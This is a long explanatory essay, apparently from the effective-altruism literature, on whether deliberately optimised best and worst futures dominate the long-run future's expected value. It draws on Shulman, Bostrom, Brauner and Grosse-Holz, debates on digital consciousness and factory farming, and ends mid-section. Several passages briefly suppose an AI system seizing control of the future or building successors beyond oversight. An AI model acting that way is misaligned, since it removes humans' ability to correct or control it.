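# Do the best and worst possible futures dominate the expected value of the long-run future?

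## The question and the ideas it rests on

The expected value of the long-run future measures how good or bad the future of Earth-originating life will be on balance, with each possible future weighted by its probability. Moral philosophers and researchers in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, discuss this value, and several of them think a narrow class of possible futures largely determines it. In these futures, someone deliberately uses vast resources to make things as good or as bad as possible. Ordinary futures, in which people mostly pursue other goals, would hardly affect the total.

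A more obvious approach is to extrapolate from the present world. Brauner and Grosse-Holz, in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, tried this with a model in which humans and wild and farmed animals spread to other planets and live much as they now do on Earth. Total welfare was positive when they weighted each creature by its number of neurons, but negative when they used the square root of that number, which makes insects and other small animals count for more. They warn that changing other assumptions could flip the sign again. They therefore also took a more abstract approach, asking what future agents will want and how far they will be able to get it.

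### The argument for a positive total

One argument for optimism starts from that abstract question. It runs as follows:

1. Value adds up across lives and places: a life counts the same wherever and whenever someone lives it, and twice as many such lives count twice as much.
2. Resources that an agent uses deliberately to create value, or to create disvalue, yield far more of it per unit than resources put to any other use.
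3. In expectation, agents will devote more resources to creating value than to creating disvalue.
4. The best that a unit of resources can yield is not so much smaller than the worst is large that the difference cancels the advantage in (3).

Therefore, the expected value of the long-run future is positive.

If the first two premises hold, the two extremes alone approximate the whole sum well. Whether the sum is positive then depends on how two ratios compare. Suppose that agents devote ten times as many resources to creating value as to creating disvalue. The sum is then positive as long as the worst use of a unit of resources is less than ten times as bad as the best use is good. Premise 3 usually rests on the intention asymmetry, the claim that many more agents will pursue good outcomes than bad ones for their own sake.

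As worded, the argument makes two further assumptions. Premise 3 assumes that agents who try to create value succeed, but they may create rather little if they are mistaken about what is valuable. The conclusion assumes that the sum has a definite value. Hayden Wilkinson, in *The Unexpected Value of the Future* (2026), raises a problem for this second assumption that arises even if no possible outcome has infinite value.

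Christiano (2013), in *Why might the future be good?*, distinguishes two stories about how the future could turn out well. In the first, people whose lives matter morally want the best for themselves and bargain with each other, which creates a world that is good to live in. In the second, some people have altruistic values and use their influence to make the world better. The first story is more familiar, but the argument above belongs with the second. Someone who believes the first will care most about efficient markets, competent governments and a society that keeps running smoothly, while someone who believes the second will worry more about what the people of the future value.

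### What the terms mean

*Expected value* is the sum of the values of all possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. If a future has a 60% chance of being worth 100 units and a 40% chance of being worth −100, its expected value is 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × (−100) = 20. Expected value is a way of ranking uncertain prospects rather than a prediction, since neither outcome in this example is worth 20.

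*Tail outcomes* are possible futures near the best or worst end of the range of value. MacAskill's essay series *Better Futures* (2025), partly written with Fin Moorhouse, defines a best feasible future as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. It defines a near-best future as one with at least 90% of the value of a best feasible future.

Rare outcomes can outweigh common ones, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the best future has a probability of 1% and a value of 1,000, the worst has a probability of 0.5% and a value of −1,000, and ordinary futures make up the remaining 98.5% and have a value of 1. The expected value is 10 − 5 + 0.985, or about 6. Changing the value of ordinary futures to −1 only lowers it to about 4. But if ordinary futures stay at 1 and the worst future is three times as bad as the best is good, at −3,000, the expected value falls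 to about −4. Its sign therefore depends on the *exchange rate*, meaning how much of the best outcome is needed to balance a given amount of the worst. People with a suffering-focused view give preventing suffering more weight than creating happiness, or even absolute priority over it. They set the exchange rate high, and some hold that no amount of the best outcome would be enough.

Premise 1 expresses a *total view* in population ethics, the branch of moral philosophy that compares outcomes in which different people, or different numbers of people, exist. On a total view, the value of an outcome is the sum of the welfare in it. A world of two billion happy people is twice as good as a world of one billion equally happy people, and adding a life with more suffering than happiness makes any world worse.

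Many people doubt that adding happy lives makes the world better. On a *person-affecting* view, our obligations are mainly to people who already exist or who will come to exist, and nobody loses anything by never being born. In an August 2022 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, MacAskill replied that it seems clearly wrong to create someone who will live for ten years in extreme torment. If misery counts against creating a life, he asked, why should happiness not count in favour? Defenders of the person-affecting view can reject this symmetry between misery and happiness, and MacAskill himself calls population ethics one of the hardest areas of moral philosophy. Rejecting the symmetry makes the best possible futures contribute much less to expected value, without reducing the contribution of the worst ones.

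An *optimiser* is an agent, group or system that directs resources towards whatever best serves its goal. The usual example is the paperclip maximiser, an imagined AI system that turns all the matter it can reach into paperclips. A government or a religious order could also be an optimiser. The argument concerns *valuable optimisers*, whose goal is what is morally good, and *disvaluable optimisers*, whose goal is what is morally bad. The paperclip maximiser is neither, because its goal is only to make paperclips.

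A *side effect* is good or harm that an agent causes while pursuing a goal other than doing good or harm. Factory farming is the clearest example. As Brauner and Grosse-Holz point out, people developed its technologies because they wanted to eat meat, and in doing so caused enormous harm to animals. They also count slavery and wars over resources as side effects. Side effects can also be good, as when people vaccinate wild animals against rabies.

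The two authors describe what future agents might want by comparing those agents' preferences with the ones we would hold after an idealised process of reflection. They consider only *other-regarding* preferences, which concern the world beyond the agent's own situation. These can be unkind, as hatred of an enemy is. *Parallel* preferences agree with our reflected ones, *anti-parallel* preferences are their opposite, and *orthogonal* preferences are unrelated to them. If on reflection we would want a certain class of beings to be free, an agent with parallel preferences also wants them to be free, an agent with orthogonal preferences does not care, and an agent with anti-parallel preferences wants them to be unfree as an end in itself. The paperclip maximiser has orthogonal preferences because it has no particular aversion to flourishing life, just as people have no particular aversion to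 paperclips.

Orthogonal preferences can still lead to conflict. Some conservationists want to keep ecosystems intact, and some people concerned with animal welfare want wild animals to suffer less. Neither group opposes the other's aim in itself, but they may give opposite advice about whether to destroy a habitat. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think such parties have far more room for compromise than parties with anti-parallel preferences would.

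This makes "good" relative to somebody's reflection, but MacAskill holds that the discussion can proceed whether or not there are objective facts about value. Where a moral realist, who believes in such facts, speaks of the correct moral view, an antirealist can usually substitute the preferences she would have after some ideal process of reflection. The substitution does affect how much agreement to expect from future agents. Parallel preferences should be common if there are moral facts that careful thinkers tend to discover, but people may end up with different values if reflection only develops the ones they started with.

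### Why space settlement makes the future so large

In practice, nearly all these writers use "the long-run future" to mean a future in which humans or their successors settle space. They focus on this future because of the number of lives at stake. The standard estimate of that number comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimated how many people the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, could support. He took it to contain about 10¹³ stars, and cited an estimate that a civilisation with advanced technology could draw about 10⁴² computing operations per second from each star. A human brain needs about 10¹⁷ or fewer, so each star could support about 10²⁵ simulated human minds, and the whole supercluster about 10³⁸. Every century of delay in settling it therefore forgoes about 10³⁸ human lives. For readers who doubt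 that simulated minds are possible, Bostrom also gave figures for biological humans. If each star could sustain 10¹⁰ of them, the supercluster could hold 10²³ at once, and a delay of one second would forgo more than ten trillion lives.

These figures are far larger than anything possible on Earth alone. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, MacAskill estimated that if humanity lasted only as long as a typical mammal species, there would be about 1,000 future people for every person alive today. That is about eight trillion people, fewer than Bostrom's cautious figure for a single second. So even if the probability of settling space is modest, futures in which it happens contain nearly all expected lives. Brauner and Grosse-Holz therefore use "a future with humanity" to mean one with space settlement.

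Bostrom wrote about the value lost by delaying expansion, but later authors mostly use *astronomical waste* for expansion that fails or goes wrong, according to the Effective Altruism Forum wiki's entry on the phrase. Bostrom also argued that failure matters far more than delay. Because galaxies last for billions of years, he reckoned that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. He defined an existential risk as one that threatens to annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or to permanently and drastically curtail its potential.

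The scale argument does not depend on hedonism, the view that only pleasure and pain matter. Bostrom allows for goods such as friendship, noble character and beauty, and he needs only some significant component of value to add up across people without a heavy discount for time. But adding up value this way has a counterintuitive implication, which *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, illustrates with a thought experiment. It describes a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion people at any time, all wonderfully happy and free. Intuitively, we should not give this up for a 0.1% chance of a better future and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction, however good the better future would be. On a total view, any future more than a thousand times as good would justify the gamble, and Bostrom's 10³⁸ equally happy lives would be 10²⁷ times as good.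 Someone who cannot accept this may prefer a view on which value has an upper limit. If the common-sense utopia comes close to that limit, the best futures are only a little better than merely pleasant ones and cannot dominate expected value.

The size of these numbers doesn't determine whether the future's expected value is positive or negative, because the same stars could power 10³⁸ minds in agony. Bostrom assumed that the lives would be worth living. He called this a weak assumption, since a civilisation able to settle the supercluster would probably be able to provide the minimal conditions for a worthwhile life. But such a civilisation might not want to provide them. His argument is also most convincing for the settlers themselves. As Brauner and Grosse-Holz observe, powerful agents might create far greater numbers of powerless beings, such as farmed animals or digital minds made for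 work or entertainment, whose welfare would depend on how much the powerful cared. The four-premise argument is meant to justify the optimism that Bostrom's estimate assumes.

### How the argument developed

The argument developed over about fifteen years, much of it in blog posts. In *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?*, Shulman (2012) proposed that matter arranged to yield the most pleasure or the most pain per unit of energy, which he called hedonium and dolorium, would outweigh all other life in the total. A year later Christiano argued that deliberate efforts to make the world good would supply most of its value even if altruists controlled only 1% of resources. In 2017 Ben West wrote up the argument that people are lazy rather than cruel, so suffering should decline as technology makes it unnecessary. Brauner and Grosse-Holz compared parallel and anti-parallel preferences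 in 2018 and concluded that space settlement has positive expected value on most views that judge outcomes by welfare. MacAskill, whose book *What We Owe the Future* came out in 2022, told 80,000 Hours that the "crucial asymmetry" is between futures shaped by people trying to do the best thing possible, which he can imagine, and futures that go as badly as possible, which he finds very hard to imagine. Forethought's work in 2025 and 2026 has shifted the discussion to whether a surviving civilisation would come close to the best future, and MacAskill puts the expected value of the future, given survival, at less than 10% of that of the best feasible futures.

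### Why the sign matters

In *Pessimism about the Future*, the philosopher Roger Crisp asks readers to imagine a huge asteroid that would destroy all sentient life on Earth and make it impossible for such life to evolve again. He calls people optimists if they judge that the collision would be very bad overall, pessimists if they judge that it would be good overall, and agnostics if they think the goods and bads are too unclear, or too hard to compare, to support either judgment. Crisp argues that pessimism is at least as reasonable as the other two positions, mainly because the worst suffering is so terrible, but he does not claim that pessimism is true.

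In the simplest model, extinction leaves an empty universe with a value of zero, and survival leads to a future with expected value *V*. An action that raises the probability of survival by one percentage point then adds 0.01 × *V* in expected value. If *V* is positive and as large as Bostrom's numbers suggest, hardly any other action could do as much good. If *V* is negative, the same action does expected harm on a comparable scale. Bostrom's advice that utilitarians should minimise existential risk therefore depends on the sign of *V*, at least when the risk is extinction.

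The model leaves out the possibility, noted by Brauner and Grosse-Holz, that if humanity died out, another species, extraterrestrials or an uncontrolled AI system might settle space instead, perhaps with worse results. It may also be impossible to put a defensible number on *V*. *Should we expect the future to be good*, a paper on the website of the Center on Long-Term Risk, concludes that we have no principled way to assign a precise probability to the future being good, because so many unknown factors will interact to produce it. A reader who accepts this has no case against survival, but also lacks the case for treating it as the overriding priority. Brauner and Grosse-Holz say they would give priority to other ways of improving the future if we could not be sure that reducing extinction risk was positive.

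## Why deliberately optimised outcomes could outweigh everything else

The argument for premise 2, that deliberately optimised resources have a high yield, goes back to Shulman's short 2012 post *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?* He wrote it for hedonistic utilitarians, who judge an outcome by its pleasure minus its pain and may wonder what to expect from a civilisation that settles the galaxy.

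### Shulman's approximation

Shulman begins by observing that life on Earth produces little pleasure and pain compared with what the available energy could produce. Most of the Sun's energy never passes through a nervous system. *How many lives does the future hold?* (Newberry, 2021) puts the Sun's output at about two billion times the energy that sustains all life on Earth, even if all the sunlight that falls on the planet is counted as sustaining life.

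Very efficient computers could run software that reproduces the workings of animal nervous systems (emulations), using much less energy than the animals need. Shulman calls a lump of such mature computing hardware "computronium".

The last step is to optimise the software. An emulated animal would still use much of its computation for tasks such as balance and vision, which may contribute little to how good or bad it feels. A designer who cared only about pleasure could keep the features that produce it and remove the rest. The result would be hedonium. Doing the same for pain would produce dolorium.

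Suppose a civilisation spends more than a trivial part of its resources on either. A hedonistic utilitarian can then, according to Shulman, approximate the value of settling the galaxy as

*V* ≈ *E*(hedonium) × *H* − *E*(dolorium) × *D*

Here *E*(hedonium) and *E*(dolorium) are the expected amounts of each, measured by the energy they use. *H* is the pleasure hedonium yields per joule, and *D* is the pain dolorium yields per joule. Shulman assumes by default that *H* and *D* are equal, though critics dispute this. The formula leaves out all biological life, on Earth or on terraformed planets, and all computronium used for other purposes.

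These two omissions need separate justifications. Biological life can be left out because it is inefficient and there would be so little of it. But a civilisation with very efficient computers would use them for its other purposes too, and some of that computing might be conscious. Deliberately optimised computing would then differ only in its software, not its hardware. Shulman writes that computronium optimised for other tasks "would seem" to be orders of magnitude less important, but he doesn't argue for the size of the gap. Much of premise 2 therefore depends on his last step, which he defends least.

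The condition about a non-trivial share of resources can also fail. A commenter under the post imagined many cultures and technologies competing as they spread through space. Those that turned their resources into pleasure would lose ground to those that used them to reproduce, so little hedonium or dolorium might ever exist. The commenter added that the amounts of hedonium and dolorium may rise and fall together, because factions that want hedonium are the ones rivals could extort by threatening to make dolorium. In that case, the difference between the hedonium and dolorium terms could be small enough for the neglected terms to matter.

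### Why minds built for work would yield less

Brauner and Grosse-Holz argue for the missing step. They compare minds optimised for value or disvalue with "sentient tools", which are minds that powerful agents create to perform tasks. The maker of sentient tools chooses the number of minds and the kind of experience that get the task done most efficiently. Someone optimising for value would instead choose the number and kind that produce the most value from the same resources, and the two designs would match only by coincidence.

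The two authors point to the human body to suggest how large the difference might be. The brain uses about 20% of the body's energy, conscious experience accounts for only a fraction of that, and peak experiences for only a fraction of that fraction. They conclude that optimised minds "might be orders of magnitude more efficient" at creating conscious experience. Digital workers have no body to feed, so the comparison does not apply to them directly, but they too may do most of their processing unconsciously and feel fairly neutral most of the time.

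*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) lists several ways in which a digital mind might get more welfare than a human from the same resources. Only some of them help premise 2. Digital minds would have a low cost of living, since they need neither housing nor medicine, but that would apply to a digital accountant as much as to hedonium. They could also think thousands or perhaps millions of times faster than humans, but a faster mind needs more hardware. At moderate speeds, the resources needed rise roughly in proportion to speed, so a faster mind gets more life per calendar year but not much more per joule.

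Optimised minds differ from working minds in how they feel. Evolution made human pleasure brief and conditional. Food is less enjoyable once we are full, and boredom and tolerance weaken most other pleasures. A designer could loosen these limits so that a mind felt intense pleasure indefinitely. More speculatively, Shulman and Bostrom suggest that a designer might achieve levels of bliss that no human brain can produce.

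The idea also applies beyond hedonism. If welfare consists in having one's preferences satisfied, a designer could create minds with preferences that are trivially easy to satisfy, such as a preference that at least fourteen stars exist. Some versions of the theory exclude unreasonable preferences, but a designer could also use virtual reality to satisfy ordinary human preferences for love, knowledge or achievement with very few resources. Other theories count love, knowledge and achievement as good in themselves, whatever the person's attitude to them, and digital minds might have these goods to a superhuman degree. Each of the main theories of welfare therefore gives the premise some support, although the best design would be rather different under each.

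It is less clear that working minds would feel neutral. For *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 experts in digital minds, AI, philosophy, forecasting and related fields. Some expected happier digital minds to be more productive, more stable or easier to sell, giving companies a reason to make them happy. Others expected punishment-based training or monotonous work to make them suffer. If strong feelings of either kind help with the work, working minds could come closer to the optimised yield than Brauner and Grosse-Holz suppose.

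### A worked example

The following numbers are purely illustrative. Suppose that agents devote 2% of all resources to creating value, 0.1% to creating disvalue, and the remaining 97.9% to neither. Suppose also that a unit of resources yields +1,000 when optimised for good, −1,000 when optimised for bad, and −1 otherwise, because ordinary activity causes slightly more harm than benefit. The average value per unit of resources is then

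0.02 × 1,000 − 0.001 × 1,000 − 0.979 × 1 = 20 − 1 − 0.98 = 18.0

If we add value and disvalue together without regard to sign, the optimised resources account for 21 out of about 22, or about 96% of the total, even though they are only 2.1% of all resources.

If the shares stay the same but the optimised yields fall to +10 and −10, the sum becomes 0.2 − 0.01 − 0.98 = −0.79. The total changes from positive to negative, although agents still devote twenty times as many resources to good as to bad. The optimised resources now account for only about 18% of all value and disvalue.

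| Yield of a unit optimised for good or for bad | Average value per unit | Part of all value and disvalue from optimised resources |
|---|---|---|
| +1,000 or −1,000 | 18.0 | 96% |
| +100 or −100 | 0.92 | 68% |
| +50 or −50 | −0.03 | 52% |
| +10 or −10 | −0.79 | 18% |

More generally, optimised resources produce more than half of all value and disvalue when their share of resources, multiplied by the yield ratio, exceeds the share that isn't optimised. The yield ratio is how many times as much value or disvalue a unit of resources produces when an agent optimises it as when nobody does. If 2.1% of resources are optimised, the ratio has to exceed about 47, and if only 0.01% are, it has to exceed about 10,000. Anyone who expects very few agents to pursue good or bad for its own sake therefore has to believe the yield ratio is correspondingly large to accept premise 2.

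The ratio also matters for a judgment in a footnote by Brauner and Grosse-Holz, which they describe as the driving force behind their optimism. They claim that the "rather good" futures contain more net value than the "rather bad" ones contain net disvalue, but not that most futures will be good. In the rather good futures, agents largely share our reflected preferences and spend many resources on optimising for value. In the rather bad ones, agents are selfish or care about things we find neutral, and hardly anyone optimises for disvalue. The net value of these rather bad futures could be positive or negative, but they expect it to be much closer to zero than that of the rather good ones.

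With the example's yields, a rather good future that optimised a fifth of its resources for value would be worth about +199 per unit, and a rather bad one −1. If optimisation yielded only +10, the same two futures would be worth +1.2 and −1. The rather good future would still be larger in absolute value, but a modest increase in the harm from ordinary activity could reverse that.

### What is known about the yield ratio

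Nobody has measured this ratio, and the closest published figures are estimates of something else. Newberry estimates that the Solar System could support about 2 × 10¹⁹ biological humans, or about 10²³ digital people if each used 20 watts, as a human brain does, and 1% of the Sun's output were available. Digital life would then be about 5,000 times as efficient. Elsewhere in the same report, Newberry uses a factor of a billion in an example for an extremely cautious reader. Bostrom's later estimates of how many biological and digital lives the whole future could hold differ by a factor of 10²³, though Newberry notes that Bostrom did not intend them to give a general conversion rate.

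These figures span about nineteen orders of magnitude, and even a precise figure would not settle whether premise 2 is true. They measure lives per unit of energy, on the assumption that every life is worth the same. They also compare digital people with biological people, while premise 2 requires comparing minds optimised for value with other minds that might run on the same hardware.

Caviola and Saad asked their respondents about digital minds with more than 1,000 times the welfare capacity of a typical human, which are closer to optimised minds. Respondents estimated what share of all digital welfare such minds would have ten years after the creation of the first digital mind. The median answer was 7.5% and the most common was 0%. Ten years is very early in the history of a civilisation that settles space, so these answers are only weak evidence of what technology could eventually achieve.

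Two of the respondents' reasons bear on the long run. Some doubted that welfare grows in proportion to computing power, so a mind with a thousand times the hardware might have much less than a thousand times the welfare. This is a good objection to building one enormous mind, but someone who wanted the most total welfare could instead build many smaller minds, of whatever size produces the most welfare per unit of computing power. Others questioned whether it makes sense to speak of a mind with a thousand times a human's capacity for welfare.

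In a reply to Shulman, Knutsson (2017) argues that asking how much pleasure a joule can produce requires a unit of pleasure, and he finds it unclear what that unit would be. He compares the question to asking whether fear or pride is more energy-efficient, counted in "fearons" and "pridons". One proposal in the philosophical literature takes the smallest difference in pleasure that a subject can notice as the unit. But a machine built to produce as many noticeable differences as possible might seem to exploit the definition, since it need not feel better than a human in any sense we care about. Knutsson thinks the question of how much pleasure a joule can produce may be meaningless.

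Knutsson's main target is the comparison between pleasure and pain. Premise 2 can start from an easier comparison, between more and less of the same kind of experience. If a unit of resources supports a thousand blissful lives under one use and a single such life under another, the first use yields a thousand times as much value, given the additivity in premise 1. This doesn't require defining a unit of pleasure. The objection is stronger where the advantage comes from bliss more intense than humans can feel, because we then have to decide how many ordinary pleasures a moment of it is worth. Knutsson also points out that a system built for the largest sum of pleasure need not produce the most intense pleasure. It might produce a vast number of mild pleasures, if those take fewer resources.

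### Whether digital minds can be conscious

Hedonium made of computer hardware is possible only if digital minds can have feelings, which Shulman and Bostrom explicitly assume. Caviola and Saad's survey respondents gave a median probability of 90% that digital minds are possible in principle and 73% that one will ever be created. Only eight of the 66 people who answered put the second probability below 50%. As its organisers warn, the survey probably included too many people who already found digital minds plausible or important, so it is better evidence of what specialists in the topic think than of what philosophers or neuroscientists in general think.

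The main affirmative argument is that consciousness seems to depend on how a brain functions rather than on what it is made of. Some respondents defended this with a thought experiment in which artificial parts gradually replace a person's brain cells while preserving the brain's functional organisation. If consciousness required living tissue, it would fade or vanish at some stage while the person went on thinking as before, which these respondents found implausible.

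This fits computational functionalism, the view that consciousness arises wherever the right kind of computation occurs. According to *What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI* (2026), this view has dominated in recent decades, but biological naturalism, which holds that only the right kind of biological system can be conscious, has been gaining ground. The paper presents biological naturalism more as a guide to which kinds of information processing matter than as a fundamentally incompatible rival.

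A computational functionalist may still deny that ordinary digital computers can be conscious, as *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) points out. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) describes one such position, the "biological computationalism" of Milinkovic and Aru. A conventional computer has cleanly separated levels, so its software works the same way whatever happens in the physics underneath. A brain's levels can't be separated like this, and energy constraints are part of how it computes. If consciousness requires this style of computation, a digital simulation of a brain might not be conscious, but an artificial system that computed in this way could be. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (2026) leaves the dispute open, holding that running on digital hardware neither rules out consciousness nor guarantees it.

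If digital computers cannot be conscious, hedonium would have to consist of living tissue or of machines that work like brains, and nobody knows how much energy these would need. The advantage in hardware would shrink, though designers could still remove boredom and pain from whatever system they used. Digital workers would feel nothing either, so much of the harm that Shulman's formula leaves out would also disappear. The total value at stake would therefore be much smaller, but optimised resources would not necessarily produce a smaller proportion of it.

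Premise 2 can hold despite considerable doubt about whether digital minds can be conscious. Suppose that a unit of resources optimised for good or for bad yields 1,000 units of value or disvalue if they can, and 10 if they cannot. With a 90% probability that they can, the expected yield is 901. Someone who put the probability at only 10% would still expect a yield of 109, and with the other numbers of the worked example unchanged, optimised resources would account for about 70% of expected value and disvalue. To reject premise 2 on these grounds, someone would need to be quite confident that digital consciousness is impossible, or to distrust calculations in which most of the expected yield comes from an improbable hypothesis.

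On other theories of welfare, a digital mind may not need to be conscious to fare well or badly. Having preferences may be enough, and Shulman and Bostrom note that we can attribute preferences to machines without making controversial assumptions about consciousness. Most of Caviola and Saad's respondents were sceptical, and the median respondent gave a 10% probability that a computer system could have welfare without consciousness.

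### A share of every future, or the whole of a few

The 2% in the worked example can mean two things. Every possible future might use 2% of its resources to create value and 0.1% to create disvalue, in which case each is worth 18.0 per unit of resources. Or 2% of possible futures might use all their resources to create value, 0.1% might use all of theirs to create disvalue, and the other 97.9% might do neither. A future is then worth +1,000, −1,000 or −1 per unit, respectively. The expected value is 18.0 either way, because it averages over both resources and futures.

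Tail outcomes dominate only if whole futures differ in how much optimisation they contain. If every future contains the same modest share of hedonium, the optimised part of each future outweighs the rest of it, but no future is much better or worse than any other. Premise 2 is a claim about resources, so we cannot tell from it alone which of these cases we are in. We also need to know how unevenly optimisation is spread across possible futures.

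How far the future is optimised may depend on how power is distributed. If many factions with different goals divide up the available galaxies, we would expect most futures to contain some optimisation for value alongside much else. If a single government or AI system takes control, the whole future may follow its goal, whatever that is. *Good v. Optimal Futures*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, mentions such a dominant power as one way the best future might come about, since it could pursue that future directly. Brauner and Grosse-Holz's "rather good" and "rather bad" futures lie somewhere in between, because they are partly optimised, to varying degrees.

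If every future has a modest share of optimised resources, the natural aim is to increase that share. If a few futures instead contain nearly all the value, the aim is to make those futures more likely, which means accepting a 97.9% chance of a slightly bad future.

### Measuring how far the tails dominate

Many degrees of concentration lie between these two cases. Tobias Baumann proposes ways to measure concentration in *Is most expected suffering due to worst-case outcomes?* He writes about suffering, but notes that the same analysis applies to value, with some complications when outcomes can be positive or negative.

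We can rank all possible futures from most to least suffering and define *S*(α) as the contribution to expected suffering from the worst fraction α of futures, counted by probability. *S*(1) is then the total expected suffering, and *S*(0.01)/*S*(1) is the share from the worst 1% of futures. One could say that extreme outcomes dominate if this share exceeds 50%, or if the worst 5% of futures account for more than 80%. Baumann stresses that any such threshold is arbitrary.

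Another method borrows from the study of income inequality. A Lorenz curve shows what part of a total belongs to each fraction of a population, and the Gini coefficient summarises the curve in a single number:

*G* = (2/*S*(1)) × ∫ *S*(α) dα − 1, with the integral running from 0 to 1

*G* is 0 if every future contains the same amount of suffering, and close to 1 if a tiny fraction of futures contains all of it. Baumann suggests that extreme outcomes dominate when *G* is at least about 0.75, and compares this with estimates of 0.61 to 0.68 for global income. If we ignore the signs of value and disvalue in the worked example, *G* is 0 when every future has the same mixture and 0.93 when futures are of three separate kinds.

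The coefficient for the actual future depends on the shape of the distribution:

- A normal distribution arises when many independent factors add up, and extreme outcomes do not dominate it.
- An exponential distribution has a Gini coefficient of 0.5.
- A log-normal distribution arises when many independent factors multiply. Its coefficient depends on σ, the standard deviation of the logarithm, and is 0.52 for σ = 1 and 0.84 for σ = 2.
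- A Pareto distribution, or power law, has a coefficient of 1/(2*a* − 1), where a smaller index *a* means a heavier tail. The coefficient is 0.33 for *a* = 2 and approaches 1 as *a* falls towards 1.

Baumann finds a log-normal distribution plausible for future suffering, since the amount may be a product of factors such as how far powerful agents cooperate and what they value. The share of expected suffering in the worst futures then depends on σ, the standard deviation of the logarithm of suffering. The worst 1% of futures contain about 9% of expected suffering when σ is 1, about 37% when σ is 2, and more than half once σ passes about 2.3. When σ is 2.3, a future one standard deviation worse than the median on the log scale contains about ten times as much suffering as the median future. The proposed thresholds are also not equivalent, because a log-normal distribution reaches a Gini coefficient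 of 0.75 when σ is about 1.6, and the worst 1% of futures then account for only about a quarter of expected suffering.

Baumann doubts that expected suffering varies between plausible futures by much more than six orders of magnitude. If six orders of magnitude cover three standard deviations on either side of the median, σ is 2.3, and the worst 1% of futures contain almost exactly half of expected suffering. A slightly different guess at the range would therefore change whether those futures contain most of it.

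How unequal the distribution is also depends on what it describes. The amount of suffering that eventually occurs may vary enormously just because we do not know how large the universe is or whether we live in a simulation. Whether digital minds can be conscious seems to be a similar question. Such uncertainty makes the distribution very unequal, but it is little help in deciding which futures to aim for or avoid. Baumann therefore prefers to compare states that the world might settle into, described by features such as who holds power and what they value, and to assign each the suffering we would now expect from it, averaging over the unresolved questions. This makes the distribution less extreme.

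He looks at other bad things for evidence on how often extremes dominate. War casualties seem to follow a Pareto distribution, and researchers often model damage from natural disasters with heavy-tailed distributions too. It is less obvious that the worst crimes do most of the harm from crime, and police forces spend a significant part of their resources on them, but not all. He concludes that worst cases deserve a substantial part of the effort to reduce suffering, but not all of it. This is much weaker than the claim that only the extremes matter, although precedents from human affairs may be a poor guide to a future in which agents can push outcomes close to physical limits.

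*Good v. Optimal Futures* argues that expected value is more concentrated in the best futures. Using Bostrom's numbers, it argues that even a one-in-a-trillion chance of a future full of simulated minds has more expected value than the certainty of a galaxy full of biological humans. A reader of the post suggested modelling the future's value as the product of the resources available, how good the agents' values are, and how efficiently they act on them. The reader expected resources to fall into separate clusters instead of varying smoothly, which is plausible if a civilisation either stays on Earth or settles many galaxies. Optimisers might create another cluster near the top of the range. A log-normal curve would then fit the distribution of value poorly and might understate how much of that value lies in the best outcomes.

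Even very strong concentration need not mean that only a handful of scenarios matter. Magnus Vinding argues this in the Center for Reducing Suffering's *On fat-tailed distributions and s-risks*, where s-risks are risks of suffering on an astronomical scale. By his figures, the richest 1% in the United States received only about 6% of total income in 2019, and it took the richest 20% to reach half. Wealth is more concentrated. The richest 1% held 35% of it in 2007, but they were still about three million people who had made their money in many different industries.

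His most extreme example is word frequency. In a standard collection of American English texts, "the" accounts for about 7% of all word occurrences, and just 135 distinct words, or 0.27% of the vocabulary, account for half. But someone trying to prevent 135 different kinds of catastrophe would have a broad focus. Similarly, the best or worst 1% of possible futures may have little in common beyond being extremely good or extremely bad.

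Vinding adds that working on the largest sources of suffering does not always do the most good. Some actions, such as persuading more people to care about reducing suffering, might slightly reduce many risks and achieve more in total than trying to prevent the few worst. He also says that we may be wrong about which futures are the worst, and that the more speculative our knowledge of them is, the more likely we are to choose the wrong one.

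## Whether harm done as a side effect could matter more

Brauner and Grosse-Holz judge that war, slavery and factory farming did more harm to their victims than good to those who profited, although those who profited mostly wanted land, labour or meat. Much of history therefore doesn't fit the worked example's assumption that resources nobody optimises for good or bad yield very little of either. If agents who are indifferent to the welfare of others control most future resources, the side effects of their actions could determine the value of the future, and the number of agents who pursue good or bad for its own sake would matter much less.

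Indifferent agents could gain control in several ways. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* points out that people might build AI systems whose goals humans would find pointless. Even if humans keep control, they may fail to preserve their goals as they modify themselves. An AI system that ruled Earth might also fear competition from extraterrestrials and hurry to build more powerful successors whose goals it couldn't check. Brauner and Grosse-Holz mention the more familiar possibility that economic and political systems often produce outcomes few individuals want, but they give this less weight because they expect future agents to have better tools for settling disagreements.

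### Factory farming

According to *Longtermism and Animals* (Browning and Veit, 2025), people raise and kill about 90 billion fish, 70 billion chickens, 1.5 billion pigs, a billion sheep and goats, and 300 million cows each year. They also catch one to three trillion wild fish. These figures come from sources published around 2020. The number of chickens has since risen to about 76 billion, according to the Vox article *Humans are on pace to slaughter 6 trillion animals per year by 2033*.

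Insects and shrimp account for most of the projected growth in farmed animal numbers. *Forecasting farmed animal numbers in 2033*, a report on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates that invertebrates could make up 95% of the farmed animals slaughtered that year, but only three quarters of those alive at any time, since farmed insects live for a few weeks. The forecast covers only a few kinds of animal and depends heavily on whether insect farms can attract investment.

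Conditions are bad for most of the land animals. Browning and Veit describe broiler chickens in windowless sheds with less than a square foot each, many of them lame because breeders have selected them for rapid growth, and sows in stalls too small to turn around in. They think most farmed animals very probably experience more suffering than enjoyment. But Brauner and Grosse-Holz cite a book, *Compassion by the Pound*, that rates only the lives of caged hens and pigs as negative, and those of beef cattle, dairy cows and even broilers as positive. Others dispute the rating for broilers.

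Farmers arrived at this system by cutting costs. Chickens once had to spend some time outdoors, because without sunlight they developed vitamin D deficiency. Once farmers could add synthetic vitamins to the feed, they could keep the birds inside for life, and antibiotics then let them pack the birds closely together.

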